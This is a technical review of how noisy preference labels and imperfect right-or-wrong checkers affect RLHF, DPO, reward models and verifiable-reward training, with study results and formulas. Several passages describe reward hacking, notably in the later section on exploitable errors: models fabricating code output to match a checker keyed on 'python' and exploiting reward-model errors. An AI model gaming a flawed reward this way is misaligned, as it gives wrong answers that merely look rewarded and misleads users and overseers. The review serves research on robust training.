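Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the reward-model method to language models, using an algorithm such as PPO. Training on the label above raises the reward model's score for the evasive answer and lowers its score for the advice. One such label has little effect, but with many, the reward model may overrate evasive answers to questions that nobody labelled. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it generates new answers and reinforces the highest-scoring ones, which may score well only because of reward-model errors that no labelled pair would reveal.

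Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, so the wrong label directly raises the probability of the evasive answer relative to the advice. When training begins, the model is identical to the starting model, so the predicted probability is one half for every pair and a wrong label has as much weight as a right one. The error can also spread to similar prompts, although DPO doesn't search for new answers that exploit it.

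Both methods limit how far the model can drift from its starting point. In RLHF, the training algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the starting model. The best policy under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(answer) × exp(R(answer) / η)

where π₀ is the probability under the starting model and R is the learned reward. Suppose the starting model gives evasive answers 10% of the time and the reward model wrongly scores them 2 points above all others. With η at 0.5, the trained model gives evasive answers 86% of the time. With η at 1 the figure is 45%, and with η at 2 it is 23%.

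A stronger penalty therefore limits the damage, but it limits the benefit of correct labels just as much. If the reward model had correctly scored clear, helpful answers 2 points above the rest, the same three percentages would apply to them. The penalty is most useful against errors on strange answers that the starting model almost never gives, because the reward model was trained on few answers like them and the language model would have to drift far from its starting point to produce them.

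### An early test with deliberate errors

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the damage from noisy labels by deliberately adding errors to them. They first trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller model, with 770 million parameters, then wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. A scripted teacher compared the answers in each pair and made some errors. They then used DPO to train the smaller model on these comparisons.

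Gao and colleagues did this for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in a conversation. They measured the win rate, the share of test prompts where the trained model's answer had a higher true score than the starting model's. A model that had learned nothing would win about 50% of the time.

The scripted teacher made one of three kinds of error. It reversed labels uniformly at random, chose winners using probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula with the score gaps divided by a temperature, or added Gaussian noise to the scores before comparing them. For each kind, the researchers adjusted the settings to produce error rates from 5% to 50% and repeated each experiment five to ten times.

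As the error rate rose, the win rate fell slowly at first and then steeply. Below an error rate of 30%, an increase of ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong, since the win rate stayed above 50%. When 50% were wrong, the labels carried no information, and training on them left the model slightly worse than before, with a win rate below 50%.

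This shape is roughly what we would expect if flips mainly reduce the effective number of labels. By the earlier formula, a set of labels with 30% flipped is worth 16% as many clean labels, and a set with 45% flipped is worth only 1% as many. But Gao and colleagues used a fixed set of prompts, so their results don't show whether more labels would have restored the win rate. They put the error rate of real preference data at 20% to 40%, which covers the flatter part of the curve and the start of the steep part.

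At any given error rate, the three kinds of noise did about equal harm, whereas in the robotics results the pattern of errors sometimes mattered a great deal. These results may not conflict, because the Bradley–Terry teacher's errors become almost uniform across pairs when its error rate is high. To get 40% of the summary labels wrong, Gao and colleagues had to set the temperature to 3.9. At that temperature, the teacher errs 44% of the time on answers 1 point apart and 32% of the time on answers 3 points apart. At a 20% error rate, the temperature is 0.9 and these figures are 25% and 3%, so the errors fall mostly on close pairs. But noise of any kind did little damage at that rate, so a difference between the kinds would be hard to see.

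They also tried strengthening DPO's built-in limit on drift. This generally didn't help, and on the summaries it sometimes lowered the win rate. This may be because flipped labels had already made the model change less than it should, and a stronger limit reduces the change further. Higher rates of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made the results significantly worse.

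Filtering worked better, but only when errors were concentrated on close pairs. Gao and colleagues used the true scores to calculate how clear-cut each pair was and removed the pairs below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 1.4 points, which removed over half of the data. The win rate still rose at every error rate with the Bradley–Terry and Gaussian teachers, whose errors are concentrated on close pairs, but not with uniform flips, which are just as common among clear-cut pairs. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and hurt performance under every kind of noise.

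The filter's scores came from the same model that determined the correct labels and judged the final answers, an advantage a real project would lack. A filter based on a reward model trained on noisy labels would make more mistakes.

### Reward models trained on partly random labels

Some newer data sets record both which answer is better and by how much. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used one with seven levels, from −3 (much worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (much better). Their reward model, built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, learns the score gaps that separate one level from the next. They replaced a share of the training labels with levels drawn uniformly at random and tested the trained model on RewardBench and RM-Bench. These benchmarks measure how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score, so guessing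 would score about 0.5.

A random label can still be correct. If one answer is truly better, three of the seven levels favour it, three favour the other answer and one is a tie. Randomising 25% of the labels therefore reverses only about 11% of them.

| Labels randomised | Reversed | Turned into ties | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 4% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
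| 50% | 21% | 7% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 11% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 14% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

If a tie counts as half a vote for each side, randomising 50% of labels weakens the majorities as much as flipping 25% of labels. Even with 75% of labels randomised, the reward model ranked 72% of RewardBench pairs correctly.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tried moving labels up or down by one level. This never reverses which answer is preferred, and it had little effect even when they moved every label. The RewardBench scores with this noise ranged from 0.808 to 0.846 and did not fall steadily as the share of moved labels rose. Chance differences between training runs may therefore be as large as the drop from 0.843 to 0.804, but they are unlikely to explain the larger drops. They didn't train a language model on these rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how the lost accuracy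 would affect a chatbot.

### Do more labels or longer training close the gap?

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding data most directly, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. They trained reward models on 40,000 and 400,000 pairs, with the original labels and with 25% of them flipped. They compared an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model with their own Bayesian one, which describes each answer by a small set of non-negative features and treats the features and their weights as uncertain. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source for two small Gemma models.

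| Reward model | Number of labels | Original labels | 25% flipped | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Gemma | 40,000 | 68.8% | 66.0% | 2.8 |
| | 400,000 | 72.1% | 69.5% | 2.6 |
| Ordinary, Gemma 2 | 40,000 | 74.5% | 71.2% | 3.3 |
| | 400,000 | 76.6% | 74.5% | 2.1 |
| Bayesian, Gemma | 40,000 | 74.2% | 71.8% | 2.4 |
| | 400,000 | 77.0% | 74.4% | 2.6 |
| Bayesian, Gemma 2 | 40,000 | 77.2% | 74.6% | 2.6 |
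| | 400,000 | 78.8% | 77.4% | 1.4 |

Ordinary reward models trained on 400,000 labels with added flips did as well as, or slightly better than, those trained on 40,000 labels without added flips. More data can therefore make up for noise, although ten times as much seems like a lot when the formula predicts that four times is enough at this flip rate.

The accuracy gap between equal numbers of noisy and original labels shrank in three of the four cases but never closed. Even so, noise may not lower the highest accuracy a reward model can reach. If each tenfold increase in data adds the same number of points, noise that effectively removes three quarters of the labels produces the same gap at every data size. The gap would close only once accuracy with the original labels levelled off, and two data sizes are too few to tell where that happens.

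Longer training, however, repeats the same labels and can make a reward model less accurate. Wang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model on HH-RLHF without adding label errors. Its accuracy on new pairs rose until about step 4,500 and then fell significantly. Accuracy also fell on pairs that GPT-4 had relabelled, so noise in the test labels doesn't fully explain the drop. Training accuracy kept rising, which suggests that the reward model was memorising wrong labels. When Wang and colleagues reversed the most suspicious 10% of labels before training, accuracy stayed stable.

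Using a larger model doesn't remove the effect of label noise. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, the squared error of reward models trained on flipped labels fell from 0.087 to 0.078 when the underlying Qwen2.5 model grew from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. Filtering the labels reduced the error of the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.066, a greater improvement than the increase in size produced.

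### Does a more accurate reward model train a better chatbot?

Preference noise often makes language models worse, but accuracy can be a poor guide to the difference in quality. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, compared versions of DPO that treat strong and weak preferences differently. In their method, a labeller sees two comparisons and says in which one the preferred response wins by more. The score gap in the weaker comparison then becomes a margin that the gap in the stronger one should exceed.

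The training data for this method comes in two versions, both made of pairs of comparisons. In the balanced version, every comparison is the stronger one in its pair equally often. In the random version, comparisons are paired at random, so clear-cut ones are the stronger one more often. The table shows how accurately each trained model predicted preferences and how often its answers beat those of a model trained with ordinary DPO, according to a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO had an accuracy of 71.2%.

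| Method | Accuracy | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Same margin for every pair | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Margin from known scores | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Strong preferences weighted more | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Learned margins, balanced | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Learned margins, random | 71.1% | 62.4% |

The balanced version was by far the most accurate, but the random version, which was the least accurate, wrote better answers. Chittepu and colleagues found that the balanced version got more of the weak preferences right and more of the strong ones wrong. Accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, although errors on weak preferences do very little harm.

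The size of the reward model's errors matters for the same reason. Afsharrad and colleagues compared their graded reward model with an ordinary one on RewardBench. The ordinary model made 433 errors, scoring the worse answer higher by 3.8 points on average. The graded model made 282 errors, with an average gap of 0.5 points. Part of the difference between the average gaps may arise because the two models' scores need not be on the same scale.

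Accuracy also poorly predicts what happens when training pushes the reward as high as it can. Duan and colleagues used three reward models to pick the best of up to 405 answers. As the number of answers grew, the ordinary reward model gave its picks the highest scores of the three, but a separate reward model standing in for human judgement rated those picks the lowest. A small error on an unusual kind of answer barely affects accuracy on a fixed test set, but it can change which of 405 answers the model picks.

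These experiments explain how accuracy and answer quality can diverge, but they don't show what happens when the labels get worse. Chittepu and colleagues tested how label errors affect the final language model. Win rates fell as noise increased when they flipped the labels about preference strength uniformly, but held steady or rose slightly when errors were more likely on comparisons of similar strength. At the heaviest noise level, the labeller was right only about 53% of the time when two preferences differed in strength by 2 points.

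That is a mild test, though, because these errors affect only which preference is labelled as stronger. The data still recorded the right winner within each pair, so even a reversed strength label trained the model towards a better answer. A wrong label in ordinary preference data marks the worse answer as the winner, and these results don't show that DPO can tolerate such errors.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* traces the effect of wrong labels through to a trained policy. Its labels rate single answers as good or bad instead of comparing two. Its method, SelectiveRM, matches labels with the reward model's predictions for answers of similar meaning. A match gets a higher penalty when the answers differ in meaning or when the label disagrees with the prediction. SelectiveRM leaves the labels with the highest penalties unmatched, so they have no effect on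 training. It works best when the share it leaves out is close to the true error rate, which a real project would have to estimate.

The researchers then used each reward model to train Qwen2.5-7B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to a prompt against each other. Another AI model judged the safety of the trained models' answers to three sets of harmful or difficult prompts. CSGN and ILDE, two earlier methods, allow the error rate to vary from answer to answer. In the second column, 1 would mean the reward model's predictions were perfect.

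| Reward model | Variation in true labels explained | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.642 | 0.727 | 0.217 | 0.658 |
| CSGN | 0.738 | 0.730 | 0.219 | 0.668 |
| ILDE | 0.752 | 0.740 | 0.255 | 0.671 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.772 | 0.745 | 0.268 | 0.684 |

Language models trained with better reward models were safer on all three tests, but larger improvements in the reward model didn't always bring larger improvements in safety. Going from no correction to CSGN improved the reward model far more than going from CSGN to ILDE, yet it raised the HarmBench score by only 0.003, compared with 0.010 for going from CSGN to ILDE. The study also included no policy trained on clean labels for comparison, so we can't tell how much damage the wrong labels did or how much of it SelectiveRM repaired.

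Duan and colleagues also trained a policy with PPO, but without adding label errors, so their evidence about noise covers only the reward model. The policy's answers beat the starting model's in 50% of comparisons and lost in 22%, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

### How much do the remedies help?

The table shows how much each remedy improved results on noisy labels. The tests use different measures, so only rows from the same test can be compared.

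| Test | Remedy | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model on safety ratings (*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*) | Loss corrected with estimated error rates | Error 0.089 | Error 0.083 |
| | Two networks that select labels for each other | Error 0.089 | Error 0.082 |
| | SelectiveRM | Error 0.089 | Error 0.057 |
| Reward model on 40,000 pairs, 25% flipped (Duan and colleagues) | Label smoothing | Accuracy 66.0% | Accuracy 65.7% |
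| | Margins | Accuracy 66.0% | Accuracy 68.5% |
| | Bayesian reward model | Accuracy 66.0% | Accuracy 71.8% |

The corrected loss did as well as training on clean labels in Chowdhury and colleagues' film-review test, where the flip rate was known and uniform. It helped much less when the rates varied between answers and had to be estimated. On the safety ratings, the simpler filter, in which two networks select labels for each other, did about as well as the corrected loss, while SelectiveRM reduced the error by over a third. But SelectiveRM's reward model was a small network on top of features from an existing reward model, which had already learned a lot about good answers from other data. That probably made wrong labels easier to spot.

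The Bayesian reward model beat the ordinary one by 5.8 points with flipped labels and by 5.4 points with the original ones, so most of its lead does not come from resisting noise. Duan and colleagues trained it with a learning rate five times as high as the ordinary model's, which may account for some of the lead.

Label smoothing worked no better for language models than in the robotics experiments. Adjusting each label separately is more promising. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders, then averaged the ten models' scores for each response. In about a quarter of the training pairs, the recorded loser had a higher average score than the recorded winner, even though the models had been trained on that label.

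GPT-4 agreed with 16% of the labels in the group of pairs with the lowest gaps, 54% in the group with gaps closest to zero, and 96% in the group with the highest gaps. A reward model trained only on the worst fifth of the labels did worse than guessing, but reversing those labels made them about as useful as normal data.

Their method uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the average gap into a target probability. A gap of zero gives a target of 50%, so the reward model is trained to score the two answers equally. For the question about studying, the gap is −5.86, so the target for "That's a tough one" is 0.3%, which in effect reverses the label.

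Wang and colleagues then trained language models with PPO on the adjusted rewards. They had GPT-4 Turbo compare these models' answers with those of models trained with ordinary RLHF, using 100 prompts per test.

| Remedy | Harmful prompts: wins–losses | Ordinary requests: wins–losses | Summaries: wins–losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger margins for clearer preferences | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 |
| Reversing suspect labels | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 |
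| Separate target for each label | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 |

The rest of the 100 comparisons were ties. Reversing suspect labels made a large difference on harmful prompts but none on ordinary requests, and its lead on summaries could be due to chance. Margins alone, which don't remove wrong labels, helped most with summaries, where the researchers say the labels contain less noise. A loss of accuracy also didn't rule out better answers, since a reward model with margins still lost accuracy late in training on HH-RLHF but produced a safer chatbot than the ordinary reward model did.

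None of these studies measured the benefit of having more annotators label each comparison, but we can estimate it for random errors. If each annotator is independently wrong 25% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 16% of the time, and a majority vote of five is wrong 10% of the time. Near the flat part of Gao and colleagues' curve, reducing the error rate from 25% to 16% would add less than ten points to the win rate.

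Spending the same money on new pairs may be better than labelling each pair several times. By the earlier formula, 3,000 single labels with a 25% error rate are worth about 750 clean ones. Collecting three labels for each of 1,000 pairs and taking the majority vote gives the equivalent of only about 470, because the vote discards the difference between a 3–0 result and a 2–1 result. Repeated labels are still useful when new pairs are scarce or a model is likely to memorise single mistakes, and they show which pairs people disagree on.

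## Does a noisy right-or-wrong reward change the speed of training or its end point?

Some of the most direct tests of whether noise changes the speed of training or its end point use answers marked right or wrong instead of comparisons. A language model writes several answers to a maths or programming problem, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, for example by comparing a number with an answer key or running a program on a set of tests. Researchers can add a known amount of error to these rewards and use the original checker to measure true accuracy throughout training.

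### A model in which noise only slows training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how such errors affect GRPO, the method that scores several answers to a prompt against each other. Their result depends on one number:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the checker misjudges 10% of each, J is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. If it reverses each mark with probability ε, J is 1 − 2ε, the same factor by which flipped comparison labels shrink a majority's margin.

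Suppose the language model answers a problem wrongly with probability p. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, σ. Right and wrong answers differ by J in average reward, so after this step they differ by J/σ.

An update shifts the log-odds of a wrong answer in proportion to this difference and to p(1 − p), because the model must produce both right and wrong answers to learn from the contrast. Converting the shift into a change in p brings in p(1 − p) a second time. With k for the step size,

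change in p per update = −k × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

The sign of J sets the direction of training, because only J can be negative here. If J is positive, p falls towards 0 and the model improves. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move. If J is negative, p rises towards 1 and the model gets worse. Among checkers with a positive J, noise changes the speed of training but not its end point.

When few wrong answers remain, σ approaches a constant, σ₀ = √(m(1 − m)), where m is the share of right answers that the checker rejects. If m is above zero, the share of wrong answers after t updates is then roughly

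p ≈ σ₀ / (k J t)

With both error rates at 10%, σ₀ is 0.30 and J is 0.8, so σ₀/J is 0.375. With both at 30%, σ₀ is 0.46 and J is 0.4, so σ₀/J is 1.15, and training takes about three times as many updates to reach the same small share of wrong answers. Under this formula, going from 2% wrong to 1% takes as long as all the training before it at either noise level, so a noisy run can look as if it has leveled off at a lower accuracy when it is still improving.

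### What the result assumes

The starting model must already get the problem right sometimes, because if p is exactly 1, the equation gives no change, however good the checker is. The checker's errors must also be random, with an answer's chance of being marked incorrectly depending only on whether the answer is right. The equation treats each problem separately and follows the average update, so it leaves out random variation from small samples.

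It also leaves out the penalty that many training runs apply when a model moves away from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, p settles at a level that depends on J. In an invented example where the starting model is wrong half the time and the reward's step size is ten times the penalty's, their equations give a final error rate of about 7% with a perfect checker. With both of the checker's error rates at 30%, the final error rate is about 21%, and more training would not close the gap.

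Rad and colleagues tested the theory without the penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 updates, or two passes through the data, and drew a new random error for each answer. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of held-out problems on the first try. The table shows averages over five runs.

| J | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Problems solved after training |
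|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J. But the noisy runs had not caught up with the clean one when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they take no position on where the curves would end.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ, perhaps because of σ. For a problem that the model gets wrong 87% of the time, the equation predicts learning about 2.3 times as fast when the checker's only errors are rejecting right answers as when its only errors are accepting wrong ones. The advantage reverses once the model gets the problem right more than half the time.

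Random errors lowered performance more in other experiments. Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*, cites work by Omar El Mansouri and colleagues in which random flips lowered it by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so they don't contradict Rad and colleagues' theory. They also lacked the usual limit on the size of each update, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

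### Three studies that seem to disagree

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports losses of up to 11.4 points on maths tests. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports an average loss of only about 2 points when 30% of rewards were wrong. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), tolerance depended on the model and the subject. Some pairs coped with 70% wrong labels, while others got worse at 50%.

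| Study | Models | Training data | Errors | Training length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12,769 maths problems | Fixed wrong answers that the model had produced itself | Three passes through the data |
| Plesner and colleagues | Mainly Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B | 374 Python problems | Random reversals, drawn again each time a problem comes up | About 260 steps |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Usually 2,048 problems in maths, science or graph puzzles | The model's most common wrong answer, fixed as the label | Several hundred steps |

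### Random errors and fixed errors

Unlike a random error, a fixed wrong label can make the reward consistently favor a wrong answer. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 15 but the answer key gives 12. The checker then rejects every 15 and accepts every 12. The true-positive rate on this problem is zero, and J is negative if the model ever answers 12. If 30% of a data set's labels are wrong in this way, the average J is still positive, but neither it nor an average flip rate shows which problems have a reversed reward.

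Zhu and Kang used errors of this kind. The model trained with every label wrong finished 11.4 points below the model trained on clean labels on AIME, a difficult maths competition, and about 9 points below it on two other sets of tests. The average gap across the benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% of labels wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

They also studied real mistakes in 600 examples of turning questions into database queries. Human reviewers had to correct 62% of the examples. After ten passes through the data, models trained on the original labels were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

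The errors in Plesner and colleagues' experiment could average out over repeated draws. Each step used 48 problems, so each of the 374 problems came up about 33 times in 260 steps, with a new chance of error each time. The probability that most of a problem's 33 draws are wrong is under 0.01% at an error rate of 20% and about 12% at 40%.

Late in training, Qwen3 8B's average score on the test problems was within 1 point of its score with clean rewards at error rates up to 20%, and 2 points below it at 30%. At a 40% error rate, its best score was 8 points lower than its best with clean rewards, and at 50% it was 30 points lower. These are rough estimates, because the test set had only 90 problems. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference from clean rewards runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

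The main experiment also used a mild form of noise, in which an error reversed the rewards of all 16 answers to a problem at once. If all 16 are right, their rewards are still equal after the reversal, so the model learns nothing from them. Reversing only one of those rewards makes a right answer look like the only bad one. At an error rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.89 with reversals of whole groups and between 0.85 and 0.86 with reversals of single answers or single tests, compared with 0.90 for clean training.

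Real checkers fall in between. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that a checker's errors on answers to the same problem tend to occur together, although differences in problem difficulty may explain part of this. If the problem itself causes the errors, they will probably recur on the next pass.

Gupta and Joshi also attribute most of the dispute to the type of error. But even when the errors are fixed, a model can still improve on some mislabelled problems, because it applies what it learns on one problem to others. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with half of the labels wrong. Early in training, the model improved about equally on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems. Later, its progress on the mislabelled ones fell behind.

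They used this early progress to repair labels, replacing a problem's given label with the model's most common answer once that answer was stable and becoming more frequent. In an experiment with 800 problems, half had wrong labels that the model was very unlikely to produce. The repairs raised average accuracy on six maths tests from 36.1% to 44.9%, which matched the accuracy with repairs when only 10% of labels were wrong. The original labels had therefore kept the model from learning as much as it could from the same problems.

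### Memorisation and the starting model

Rahman and colleagues used almost the same kind of error as Zhu and Kang but reached a more favourable conclusion. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most models performed close to how they did with clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% wrong, but Llama models in those subjects and Qwen models on graph puzzles got worse when 50% or more were wrong.

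The two studies' results differ partly because they defined tolerance differently. Rahman and colleagues asked whether a model kept most of its improvement, while Zhu and Kang counted every point lost. Rahman and colleagues also kept only problems that the model solved in some but not all of 16 attempts, so the model was capable of solving every problem.

Memorisation seems to explain why Llama did worse. In maths, its training reward rose almost as fast with wrong labels as with right ones, so it was learning the wrong answers. Even when its answers were right, the reasoning often didn't support them. Rahman and colleagues then gave a small Llama model further training on 52 billion tokens of maths text and on worked solutions with full reasoning. After that, it improved even with 70% of labels wrong. They advise using computing power for this kind of preparation, because longer reinforcement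 learning is unlikely to help once the training reward has levelled off and test accuracy isn't rising.

The starting model can also matter when rewards are flipped. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Ang Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a maths test with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards flipped on only 30% of questions. J is 0.4 at that flip rate, so Rad and colleagues' theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

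### Wrong labels that were right

Some evidence that training tolerates wrong labels came from data that was less noisy than it seemed. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on labels that were supposedly all wrong, and it scored within 5% of a model trained on clean labels on MATH-500, a maths test. Zhu and Kang checked those labels and removed 16.4% of the data because the "wrong" answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker did not recognise the right answer in a different form. With the remaining labels, the gap from clean training on MATH-500 was 9 points.

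This can't explain Plesner and colleagues' results, because they created their errors by reversing the outcomes of real tests.

A gain on MATH-500 is weak evidence that a model learned anything from a noisy reward. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem, reproduces the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so Qwen had probably seen many of the problems before. Purely random rewards raised Qwen's score on this test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1.

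### Errors that the model can exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and consistent errors on the same task. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B to add and subtract decimals for 500 steps. Every step used new problems, so the models couldn't memorise labels. Training without these errors raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90%.

Random errors mostly delayed learning, and accuracy ended near the level reached without errors. However, Gupta and Joshi note that OLMo finished lower when the checker rejected half of its right answers. Even consistent rejections often did no lasting harm. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

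Consistently accepting wrong answers lowered final accuracy. When the checker accepted any number close enough to the right one, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, so the model had little left to learn from and its accuracy levelled off too low. When the checker accepted every answer containing the word "python", the models wrote code with invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Accepting every answer containing "Certainly" only caused a plateau, because a model can add that word to a correct solution.

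The initial error rate didn't predict the damage. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer let fewer wrong answers through at first than accepting them on both sides, but led to worse results. A single measurement of J has the same weakness, because J changes during training. It starts close to 1, when few answers contain "python", and falls close to zero once nearly all of them do.

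Plesner and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used a small language model as the checker. True performance peaked early at 0.70 and then declined while the checker's rewards kept rising. With a larger checker, the best score was 0.87. They ran each checker only once, so the cause is uncertain.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers, so detecting them requires separate checks of correctness. Egashira and colleagues tried using an error-free checker for some of the training steps. Using it for a tenth of the steps mostly removed the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it for half.

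### What carries over to comparison labels

When every label has the same chance of being wrong, J is positive exactly when the flip rate is below one half. Comparison labels preserve the majority under the same condition. For both kinds of feedback, it also matters whether the errors are random or consistent.

The tolerance figures don't carry over to comparison labels. A comparison has only two possible outcomes, so if 70% of the labels on a pair are wrong, most of them favour the worse item. A wrong answer key gives one of many possible wrong answers, which the model may rarely produce. Rad and colleagues' late-time formula doesn't apply either, because it assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, while a reward model also has to learn how much better one item is than another.

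The largest difference is that the checker in Rad and colleagues' experiment errs at random, independently on each answer, so further training averages the errors out. A reward model turns random label errors into consistent ones. Once it has learned too high a score for some behaviour, it gives that score every time the agent repeats the behaviour, until new labels change it. More updates on a fixed reward model therefore won't correct its errors, which makes training on one closer to Egashira and colleagues' experiment with "python" than to Rad and colleagues' random flips.
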